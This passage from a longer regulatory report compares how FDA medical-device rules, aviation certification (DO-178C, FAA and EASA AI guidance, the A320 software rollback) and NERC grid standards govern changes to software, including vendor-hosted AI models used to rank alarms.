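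If every significant update needed its own submission, device makers would have a reason not to update machine-learning models, even when new data could improve them. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers describe future changes in advance and have the agency review them once. It authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. Changes consistent with an authorised plan do not need a new submission.

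FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for a device that uses AI contain a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The FDA kept these three parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The maker includes the plan in its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. If the maker cannot fix the plan's weaknesses during the review, the FDA may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

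The description of modifications lists the maker's planned changes and the reason for each. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make each change, and whether every site will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting signals from another manufacturer's monitor, moving to updated cloud infrastructure, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

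The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components, and a table in the plan shows which method in each component applies to each listed change.

- Data management covers how the maker collects and labels new data and keeps test data separate from training data. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
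- Retraining practices identify which parts of the software may change and what prompts retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift.
- Performance evaluation fixes the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria before any change takes place. It covers the whole device, including functions that the change was not meant to touch.
- Update procedures describe how the new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, and how it monitors the device afterwards.

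The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The maker compares the unmodified device with a version containing each change on its own, then considers how the changes interact and their combined effect. A retrained model and a new monitor might each be safe in an otherwise unmodified device, but together they could produce errors that neither test would find.

### A worked example from intensive care

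One of the FDA's examples, patient monitoring software, is similar to the alarm assistant. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms without lowering sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software catches.

Suppose the cleared version catches 95% of emergencies and 40 of every 100 alarms are false. After retraining, the software still catches 95%, but only 30 of every 100 alarms are false. The maker has followed its protocol and met its criteria, so it can release the new version, record the change and update the labelling. If the new version caught only 92% of emergencies, it would fail the criteria, and the maker would have to record the failure and keep the old version in service.

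The retrained model may also turn out to predict instability before it begins. That might help patients, but the plan covered reducing false alarms, not predicting instability. Nurses would respond differently to a forecast than to an alarm about something already happening, and the maker would need a new submission to add forecasting.

The FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Otherwise, small losses could accumulate unnoticed. If a plan allowed a loss of up to one percentage point at each update, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 94.2%, then 93.4%, then 92.6%. Each version would pass when compared with the one before it, but the last would be 2.4 points worse than the device the FDA cleared.

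### Limits of a plan and what happens outside it

By law, a plan cannot take a device outside its intended use. The FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use, which specify the patients and conditions the device is for, to be too difficult to assess in advance, with some exceptions such as naming an additional compatible device. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says plans are also unsuitable for changes that address a safety problem or a recall, add new patient populations, or may need new clinical data.

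What the maker must do depends on how a change relates to the plan.

| Situation | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| The plan lists the change, and the maker follows the protocol and meets the criteria | Release the change and record it in the quality system |
| The plan lists the change, but the new version fails the criteria | Record the failure and do not release the change |
| The plan lists the change, but the maker does not follow the protocol | Probably obtain new authorisation before release |
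| The plan does not list the change | Return to the ordinary test for software changes |
| The maker wants to change the plan itself | Generally submit the revised plan for review |

A maker may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a faulty test rig. It may also choose not to make a change listed in the plan. But if it releases a significant change without following the plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it unlawful to sell, and could seize the product or seek an injunction.

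### What the hospital learns

Hospitals do not approve changes made under a plan, so they depend on the maker for information. The FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or the way staff use it. After each change, the maker should describe what it changed, how the device now performs and what data support the change. It should also explain how it will inform users, for example through a version history. The labelling should not describe changes the maker has not yet made, because a nurse might assume the device already has them.

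The law lets the FDA require the maker to notify users if a device does not work as intended under its plan. The agency also recommends that the public summary of each authorised device describe the planned changes and the tests they must pass. A hospital comparing alarm products can therefore check before buying whether a device is likely to change, and ask the maker how much notice it gives.

### A device built on someone else's model

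The FDA wrote its guidance mainly for makers who train their own models. An integrator that rents a model cannot supply everything the protocol requires. It does not know what data the vendor trained on, so it cannot show that its test cases were excluded. It also cannot explain architecture changes the vendor has not disclosed. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that the outside model can determine when the device refuses to answer and how it formats its output, while the device maker may have little access to information about that model.

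If the integrator decides when to switch versions, it can collect private alarm lists from several hospitals, agree the right order with experienced nurses, and run the current and new versions on the lists. Its plan could cover a single change, moving from one dated snapshot to the next in the same model family no more than twice a year. The acceptance criteria could require that the new snapshot rank life-threatening alarms first at least as often as both the cleared device and the current snapshot, and that every answer have the expected format. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept this change as specific enough, because the integrator would be asking it to authorise a model that the vendor may not have built yet.

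A silent update cannot comply with this plan, because the vendor puts the new version into service before the integrator tests it. This does not automatically put the integrator in breach, because the FDA does not count a change as a deviation if it would not have needed a submission anyway, and many vendor changes may be that small. But the integrator cannot tell which changes are small until it has detected and assessed them. If an update did significantly affect the ranking, the device in use matches neither the cleared version nor the plan.

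Vendors also retire old models. If a new snapshot fails the integrator's criteria, the plan requires the integrator to keep the current one, but the vendor may be about to shut it down. The integrator would then have to find another model, which the plan probably does not list, or switch hospitals to the old fixed-priority alarm list. The integrator could avoid the deadline by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then control, and have to maintain, every layer of the serving stack.

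### Software of unknown provenance

Medical software makers have long used components they did not write, such as operating systems and databases. IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, calls such components "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software not built for a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A vendor's general-purpose language model fits the first description.

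The standard requires the maker to control how it uses the component, but not to inspect how the component was built. The maker records the component's name, manufacturer and a unique designation, such as a version number. If a failure could injure someone, the maker also specifies what the component must do and what hardware and software it needs, and checks the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could create a hazard. The maker's maintenance process must cover the component's upgrades, patches and obsolescence.

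This works well for a database that the maker installs and that stays the same until the maker replaces it, but badly for a hosted model. An alias is not a unique designation, since the vendor can point it at a new version, and even a dated snapshot may not identify the safety filter or the numerical precision. Unlike database companies, model vendors do not normally publish a list of known faults, and a model's wrong answers would be hard to list. The integrator can still write down what it needs from the model, such as a list of every alarm the model received with none added, and use conventional code to check every answer against that in live use. This check would catch a missing alarm, but not a badly ranked one.

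### Notice from suppliers

ISO 13485 is the international standard for medical device makers' quality systems. The FDA's new quality rule, which took effect on 2 February 2026, replaces most of the old US requirements with the standard's 2016 edition. In a note added to *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the FDA judges the two sets of requirements substantially similar overall.

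The standard requires makers to include in their purchasing information, as applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will notify them before making any change that affects whether the purchased product can meet their specified requirements. When a maker becomes aware of any change to a purchased product, it must determine whether the change affects the device. An integrator whose detection tests on the vendor's service raise an alarm would therefore have to follow up the alarm.

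The notice clause binds the maker, and a vendor that does not sell medical devices can refuse to sign a notice agreement. The clause's value also depends on how the maker writes its specification. If the specification asks only for a service that returns text, the vendor could replace the model and still meet it. If it names a dated snapshot and configuration, a replacement model no longer meets it, and the vendor must notify the maker. A maker that cannot get the agreement could buy through a host that will sign, or rely on its own tests to detect changes.

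The integrator can therefore follow a predetermined plan if the vendor keeps the old version available, lets the integrator choose when to switch, and gives notice of changes to the layers around the model. Few of the standard vendor practices described so far meet all three conditions.

### Hospitals that use a general-purpose model

A hospital might use no regulated product. Its staff could paste alarm lists into a general chatbot, or its engineers could build an assistant on a vendor's model. A model sold for general use does not become a medical device merely because a nurse asks it a medical question. The nurse's chatbot has no cleared version to compare changes with, no change control plan, and no labelling to inform staff about updates.

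The FDA has not drawn the boundary clearly for generative AI. According to Covington, the agency acknowledges in its discussion paper that some healthcare uses may fall outside its oversight, but does not say which features make software a device. The position is especially unclear for a hospital that builds a tool for its own patients. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, spoke to three experts who supported the plan.

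Until such rules exist, the hospital is both integrator and operator, and it has to supply its own change control. It would need to record the approved model and prompt, repeat a set of sentinel questions, and name someone authorised to turn the assistant off. A hospital that does none of this may be more exposed to a vendor's update than one that buys a regulated device, whose maker at least has a legal duty to investigate.

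### Uptake, recalls and performance after release

MiRa Jacobs, who directs digital health policy at the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said predetermined change control plans are in their early development stages, according to Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*. A device maker using a hosted language model therefore has little precedent to follow.

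Recall records give some idea of how AI devices perform after release. In the United States, a recall is often a correction that leaves the device in use, such as a software fix. Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 (JAMA Health Forum, 2025). Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing missed many faults that were present at release. The study counts recalls, not updates, so it cannot show whether changes made under a plan are safer or riskier than changes the FDA reviews one at a time.

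Under the 2017 guidance, a recall correction that only restores the device to its cleared specification usually needs no new submission, but one that alters the device may need one. An integrator that fixed a ranking fault by moving to a different model would be altering the device.

Recalls also miss drift, because someone has to notice a fault and report it. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes an earlier request for comment in which the FDA observed that makers assess many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. Such tests establish a starting point, but they cannot show how a device performs after conditions on the ward change.

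### Changes under European device law

In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies certify most devices that carry more than minimal risk. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a maker must tell its notified body about any planned substantial change to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. For the highest-risk devices, a change that could affect safety or performance needs the notified body's approval. Devices still on the market under certificates from the older law lose their transitional permission if the maker significantly changes their design or intended purpose.

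The 2017 regulation contained no equivalent of the FDA's plan, although the EU AI Act has its own rule for changes planned in advance. Regulators elsewhere may adopt plans in the next few years. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has finalised a document on how they could do so. The forum's version, IMDRF (2026), is not binding on any country. It has the same three parts as the FDA's and also keeps changes within the original intended use.

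### Criticisms and the FDA's answers

The most serious criticism is that both the plan and the quality rule depend on the manufacturer making a change. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, points out that the quality rule requires new testing after release when the design changes, but generative AI may change continuously or lose accuracy without a design change. She thinks plans could help but the rule itself may also need updating. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests regularly repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and monitoring for decline. These measures would catch a vendor's silent update as well as drift, because they do not depend on anyone announcing a change.

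The FDA also asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to models they do not own, and it mentions contracts and technical controls as possible means. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for handling changes range from keeping records in the maker's quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation first, with predetermined plans as one possibility for changes the maker can anticipate. If records were enough, the integrator of the alarm assistant could adopt a new snapshot within days of testing it, but if every snapshot needed authorisation, the vendor might retire the old one before the FDA had finished its review.

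Innolitics had raised a practical version of this question with the FDA in October 2024, when it asked whether a nightly performance test would be enough to detect a cloud vendor changing a model without notice. It would prefer the FDA to accept less evidence before release in exchange for continuous monitoring afterwards, arguing that a pre-launch study covers only one version of the model. Innolitics builds such devices for clients, so it would benefit from this change. Its argument is sound for a model that changes often, but monitoring detects a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. The FDA is asking for views on this trade-off. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar flexibility before but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to adopt it.

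The FDA proposes a voluntary master file to address the lack of information about vendors' models. A vendor would send confidential details of its model to the agency, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications if the vendor agreed. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. A commitment filed with the FDA might be firmer than one in a sales contract, but the FDA recognises that vendors have "limited incentive to disclose". Filing would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its device was safe.

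Makers must also write a specific plan without knowing what the vendor's next release will contain. The FDA requires specific plans because it must judge in advance whether the changed device would remain safe, which it cannot do for an open-ended list of changes. It encourages makers to discuss a proposed plan with its reviewers before they apply, but the reviewers' advice does not authorise the plan.

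None of the 2026 proposals is in force. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page for the discussion paper, states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses offering competing advice. Covington warns that formal guidance could take years, since the FDA first discussed plans for AI devices in 2019 and finalised its guidance on those plans in 2024. For now, an integrator whose vendor updates a model has to apply the 2017 questions and any plan the FDA has already authorised for its device.

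## Avionics: fixed versions, part numbers and renewed approval

An airline knows when its certified flight software changes, whereas the maker of a medical device may learn only afterwards that a vendor has changed the model inside it. Flight software runs on computers aboard the aircraft, and each version is an approved part with its own part number. A new version gets onto the aircraft only when mechanics load it or swap the computer that holds it. They follow instructions from the company that holds the design approval, check that the computer shows the expected part number, and sign for the work before the aircraft flies again. An aircraft that carries a version outside its approved design is not airworthy, and the airline may not fly it.

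Every 28 days, airlines do load a new navigation database, which lists airports, routes and radio beacons. The data come from suppliers whose methods regulators have accepted, and the software that reads the data stays the same. For the alarm assistant, the nearest equivalent would be updating its document library without changing the model.

### Failure conditions and assurance levels

Before writing flight software, engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if each function failed or worked incorrectly. The most severe outcome sets the design assurance level, from A to E, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains that US and European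 regulators both accept the standard.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within a decision, shown to change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
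| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a significant rise in crew workload | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | No effect on safety | None | No set coverage |

Regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. No test campaign could run long enough to demonstrate that rate, so DO-178C also calls for evidence of how the developer specified, wrote and reviewed the software.

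The level for a cockpit version of the alarm assistant would depend on what else the pilots can see. If the assistant's list replaced the aircraft's own warning display, a model that ranked an engine fire below a cabin-temperature message could delay the crew's response, and the failure might count as major or worse. If the existing display stayed beside the list and kept showing warnings in their fixed priority, engineers might argue that a bad ranking was only a minor failure, which would mean level D.

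### From a proposed change to a new part number

If a supplier wants to alter the filter that smooths an airspeed reading in a flight computer, the change goes through these steps under DO-178C.

1. Proposal. An engineer files a problem report or a change request against the baseline. The baseline identifies the exact requirements, source code, compiler and test results behind the approved version.

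2. Change impact analysis. Engineers trace the filter from its requirement to the code and the tests, then to every other function that uses the smoothed airspeed. They also check the effect on timing and memory, and whether the flight manual needs new wording.

3. Reverification. The supplier repeats the reviews and tests for the changed code and for everything the analysis found to depend on it. At level A, someone other than the author has to check much of this work. Parts that the change doesn't touch keep their earlier evidence, which is what makes a small change affordable.

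4. Release. A configuration index lists every item in the new version and how to rebuild it. The supplier gives the version a new part number and archives it with the tools that produced it. The previous version stays in the archive.

5. Approval. The holder of the design approval classifies the change as major or minor, and the classification decides who has to approve it.

6. Loading. Airlines receive a service bulletin with instructions. Mechanics load the software, and the computer rejects a corrupted or incomplete copy.

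The classification applies to changes to the type design, which consists of the approved drawings, specifications and software versions that define an aircraft model. Under US regulations, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. European rules define the two classes in nearly the same words. Under software guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a change to level A or B code is major unless it only moves a parameter within a range the developer has already verified. A change to level C code is major if it alters the code deeply.

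| Change | Who approves it in the United States | Who approves it in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change to the type design | The manufacturer, by a method the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted | EASA, or a design organisation that EASA has authorised |
| Major change by the aircraft's manufacturer | The FAA, often relying on company engineers to whom it has delegated part of the work | EASA, or the manufacturer for the kinds of major change EASA has cleared it to approve |
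| Major change by another company | The FAA, through a supplemental type certificate | EASA, through a supplemental type certificate |

Equipment such as a radio can hold its own approval, separate from the aircraft's. The manufacturer may make minor changes on its own but needs a new authorisation for a major one.

Airlines don't approve these design changes, but they can decline an optional update or postpone it until the aircraft's next heavy maintenance, which users of a hosted model usually cannot do. An airline loses that choice only when a regulator makes the change compulsory through an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. According to proposed EASA guidance, manufacturers must still classify and certify a change imposed by a directive under the ordinary rules.

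### The A320 goes back a version

On 30 October 2025, the nose of JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, dropped without a command from the pilots, and several people on board were hurt. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost little height, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). Airbus's preliminary assessment identified the elevator aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings, as a possible contributor. The affected computers ran software version L104.

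Airbus publicly blamed intense solar radiation, which it said could corrupt data the flight controls depend on, and estimated that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide might need a fix. EASA describes the fault as a susceptibility that a software update introduced. The agency concluded that, in the worst case, the elevator could move uncommanded and load the aircraft beyond what its structure can bear.

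On 28 November Airbus sent an alert to operators, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to return each affected aircraft to the earlier version, L103+, before its next flight. An aircraft away from a suitable base could make up to three flights to reach one, but it could not carry passengers or fly routes far from a diversion airport. Once an aircraft was back on L103+, the airline could not reinstall L104.

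The part numbers show how precisely the order could identify its target.

| Computer | With L104 | With L103+ |
|---|---|---|
| Data loadable | 3945129118 | 3945129117 |
| Not data loadable | 3945128224 | 3945128223 |

Mechanics can load the older software onto a loadable computer without removing it from the aircraft. An airline cannot change the software in a non-loadable computer, so the practical remedy is to fit a different unit.

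The directives applied to aircraft in particular configurations that Airbus had listed and forbade airlines to modify any other aircraft into one of those, but they did not ban L104 outright. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US-registered aircraft, of which only about 550 were in a listed configuration and might need work. The FAA estimated the job at three work-hours per aircraft, or $255 at $85 an hour, and $140,250 for all 550. The estimate excludes parts, for which the agency had no price data, and the cost of cancelled flights.

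Several conditions made such a fast return possible. L103+ was already an approved part, so nobody had to design, test or certify anything before the first aircraft could fly again. Airbus had kept it available and knew which aircraft could take it. Airlines' records showed which part number each aircraft had, so they did not have to ground all 2,007 to find the 550. A regulator could also order every airline to act at once, even if that disrupted schedules. The user of a hosted model usually has none of these advantages.

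The approval process had nonetheless missed the fault. L104 had passed its reviews and tests, been certified and carried passengers before an aircraft malfunctioned. The affected aircraft kept flying with L104 for the 29 days between the JetBlue flight and the directives. Version control did not reveal the fault and helped only once Airbus had connected the event to a version.

A rollback order can also become outdated. The November directive named L103+ as the only acceptable replacement, so a corrected later version would have needed special permission from EASA. The agency consulted on a revision in April 2026 and issued it on 8 July, with effect from 22 July. The new directive keeps the original requirement but accepts any later computer that Airbus allows, provided it is not an L104 unit. It also recognises the service bulletins Airbus published in December and gives airlines seven days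 to amend the flight manuals of affected aircraft. It refers airlines to two older directives that restrict which parts they may install, so not every earlier version was permitted for a rollback.

### Learned AI and learning AI

The procedure assumes that engineers can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, which they cannot do with a neural network. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, explains that developers cannot derive a network's thousands of weights from the requirements of the aircraft. Bezzecchi et al. point out that the coverage measures in DO-178C also stop working, because every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree and a single test case can therefore produce 100% coverage.

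Change impact analysis is also harder for neural networks. Engineers cannot tell from the weights which answers retraining will change, so they would have to verify the whole function again.

The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed while the aircraft operates, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in service. Learned AI is trained and goes through safety assurance before it enters service. Its developer may use flight data to train an improved version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. Nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps changing, so assurance of learning AI would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a research topic that may call for new rules, such as recurrent certification.

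A hosted language model does not fit well into either of the FAA's categories, learned AI and learning AI. It resembles learned AI because its weights do not normally change as people use it. But the FAA's test for learned AI is whether the designer directly controls the algorithm, and the maker of a cockpit assistant does not control a model that its vendor can replace overnight. A new version could also reach the crew without the renewed assurance that learned AI requires. To keep the assistant in the learned category, the maker would have to keep the model fixed, most simply by installing a copy of an open-weight model on the aircraft.

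Current hardware makes that difficult. The latest versions of one widely used flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 1 GB even at one byte per weight.

The roadmap acknowledges that having to assure each new version slows corrections. Data from service can quickly reveal where a model performs badly, but the developer must assure each correction before releasing it. The FAA therefore wants methods that match the amount of assurance work on a revision to its risk. It also wants companies to gain experience on less critical functions before moving to more critical ones.

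Collins Aerospace has already taken a neural network through the existing FAA process. The compact network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, replacing a calculation that needs more computing power. The function is level D because the pilots decide whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed how this evidence would meet the rules. The FAA approved the method for this one function, and the network still had to meet the normal level D requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first US approvals to cover only models that stay unchanged after deployment.

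### A network that engineers can check completely

For some functions, engineers can fully verify a retrained network. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied simplified versions of a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots or drones how to steer away from other traffic. The correct advice already exists in a table with one entry for each combination of variables such as distance, angle and speed. The table is too big for current avionics, so researchers train a small network to reproduce it.

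A "safety net" corrects the network's mistakes. After training, the team runs the network on every entry in the original table and stores each wrong answer, with its correction, in a small lookup table. In flight, the system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks, with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes each, reproduced at least 97% of the original table. The lookup table supplied the rest, so the combined system agreed with the original at every point. It was almost a thousand times smaller for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

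This would also simplify change control. After retraining the network, a developer could repeat the complete check and rebuild the lookup table, and the combined system would give the same advice as before, however much the weights had changed. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, not the values between them. It also requires a complete list of right answers, which nobody has for alarm ranking because dozens of alarms can combine in too many ways to list.

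### Europe's proposed rules

EASA is writing general rules for AI before approving applications under them, whereas the FAA starts from individual projects. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that would implement the requirements of the EU AI Act. It sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works with a person and can act under supervision, and level 3 acts largely on its own. The draft covers levels 1 and 2. The alarm assistant would fall in level 1, because the pilots still decide what to do.

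The draft covers supervised learning, where the developer trains a model on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where the model finds patterns in unlabelled data. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, reports that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that learn during operation, and leaves generative AI for later. The draft therefore provides no way to approve a language model that ranks alarms.

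For models within its scope, EASA's position on changes resembles the FAA's rule for learned AI. The agency told the trade publisher Halldale that certified environments may not use continuous learning during operation. Developers are to train models offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented change processes (*Navigating the Runway*). Organisations would also have to set measurable performance indicators and monitor the system in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants EASA to go further. It considers systems that nobody can understand unsuitable for safety-critical use and says that calling a system "AI" does not justify less control.

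EASA's earlier concept papers, which are non-binding previews of its thinking, give more detail on what counts as a change. Bezzecchi et al. report that a developer has to trace each model version back to the data and training runs that produced it. The hardware and software that run the model must match those the developer validated. If either changes, the developer has to analyse the impact and decide which evidence to renew, because the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. This covers much of the serving stack as well as the weights. Moving a model to new chips or rounding its weights to fewer bits would trigger an analysis, even if the vendor considered the model unchanged.

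EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the scope to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge, and to level 3 systems. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's reading of the opening chapters, it also covers large language models and leaves some room for off-the-shelf ones, under strict limits on how critical the function may be. This allowance would help the integrator of an alarm assistant more than the draft rules do, but a concept paper only indicates what EASA may later require.

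These documents are all drafts or guidance. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control. Until EASA adopts binding rules, it handles applications one by one through special conditions.

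### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details, as they do with DO-178C. The equivalent for machine learning is a joint draft that the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE International calls ARP6983. The two set up their committee in 2019. In August 2025 it was still working through about 1,800 comments on a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides they presented to the FAA. The committee missed that date, and in late October 2026 its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

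The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised models that do not adapt in service, and only up to level C. Developers therefore cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. It is narrower than EASA's proposal, which also allows unsupervised learning. A second issue is to cover reinforcement learning.

The committee treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Under this rule, a retrained model is new software that needs its own qualification, so a model cannot improve gradually under an old approval. The rule fits learned models poorly because they can improve on average and still make new errors. The draft therefore sets performance thresholds and accepts a stated level of error.

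Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a more basic concern, that the draft concentrates too much on how a developer builds a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA would rather have developers measure properties of the deployed system, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the conditions it will meet. The choice between these approaches matters for any model from an outside vendor, because an avionics maker could take the FAA's measurements without the vendor's training records and repeat them on each new version. It would still need a fixed copy to measure. EASA's main concern is that the standard be ready in time to support its own rules.

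### Maintenance, dispatch and crew tablets

These rules govern what is part of the aircraft. Airlines also use software on the ground, where they can adopt a vendor's hosted model with far less formality. The FAA's roadmap lists flight dispatch, training, the drafting of manuals and predictive maintenance among the uses of AI. A mechanic's assistant that searches repair manuals has no part number and is not part of any type design, so its vendor can replace the model overnight without approval from the FAA or EASA.

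People who use a hosted model still answer for the result. A mechanic signs for a repair, and under US rules a dispatcher shares responsibility for each airline flight with the captain. A dispatcher might use a hosted model to condense dozens of airspace notices into a page. If the vendor updated the model without notice, the summary might leave out a runway closure, which earlier versions always mentioned. No certification record would show the change, and the dispatcher could catch the omission only by checking the original notices.

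EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that one of these tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety-related work without checking it, EASA suggests that the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper also notes that AI systems can be sensitive to model updates, and it lists configuration control among the evidence regulators should expect.

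The filter is harder to apply to ranking than to most tasks. Suppose an airline adapts the alarm assistant to sort the fault messages its aircraft send each night, so that mechanics see the most urgent first. Mechanics can check the faults near the top against the manual, but to catch a serious fault that the model ranked too low, someone would have to read the whole list, and the ranking would save no time. An airline that uses the assistant to decide what mechanics look at before the morning departures is therefore relying on unchecked output. By EASA's reasoning, it should qualify the tool and repeat at least part of the qualification whenever the model changes, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the change.

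Airlines can run charts, manuals and performance calculators on tablets that pilots carry into the cockpit without an airworthiness approval, as long as a failure would have at most a minor effect on safety. The airline evaluates the software, and its regulator oversees that evaluation. A hosted model that answers questions about the operations manual might qualify. An app that took live alarms from the aircraft and told the pilots which to handle first probably would not, because ranking them wrongly in an emergency could do more than minor harm. The developer would then need an airworthiness approval, and could not get one for a model that can change without notice.

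## Grid control: the operator keeps the baseline

In the North American bulk power system, which consists of the high-voltage lines and the larger power stations, the company that runs the equipment chooses the software, tests it and keeps the baseline. No regulator approves software versions for a grid control room, whereas every version of an aircraft's flight software needs an approved design.

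The rules come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes reliability standards. Once the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, utilities and grid operators must follow it, and fines for a violation can exceed a million dollars a day. NERC has authority only over companies that own, operate or use the bulk power system. A vendor that hosts a language model does none of these things, so the utility remains responsible for compliance even when the vendor makes the change.

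Three of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal with changes. CIP-010 covers configuration, CIP-007 covers security patches, and CIP-013 covers suppliers. The versions in force in late 2026 are CIP-010-4, CIP-007-6 and CIP-013-2. FERC has approved a successor to each. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that audit utilities, gives their start date as 1 July 2028 in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). Ontario will enforce them from the same day, according to IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026).

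### What the baseline contains

CIP-010-4 requires a utility to record five things about each covered device, or each group of identical devices:

- the operating system and its version, or the firmware if the device has no separate operating system
- any commercial or open-source application the utility has deliberately installed, with its version
- any custom software
- the network ports through which other machines can reach the device
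- the security patches the utility has applied

The duties depend on how much losing a system could damage the grid. The largest control centres are "high impact", and many major substations and power stations are "medium impact". Everything else is "low impact" and falls outside CIP-010. To install a new release of its conventional alarm display, a high-impact control centre follows these steps.

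1. Someone with authority approves the change and documents it, because it departs from the baseline.

2. Staff work out which security controls the change could affect, such as firewall rules, password settings or event logs.

3. They confirm that the software really comes from the supplier and that nobody has tampered with it, if the supplier provides a way to check.

4. They test the release in a copy of the control system, or in the live system if they can limit the harm, and record how the test environment differed from the real one.

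5. After installation, they check that the security controls still work.

6. They update the baseline within 30 days.

The control centre must also compare its systems with the baseline at least once every 35 days and investigate any unauthorised change. Medium-impact sites may skip the test in step 4 and the 35-day comparison.

### A vendor update passes every check

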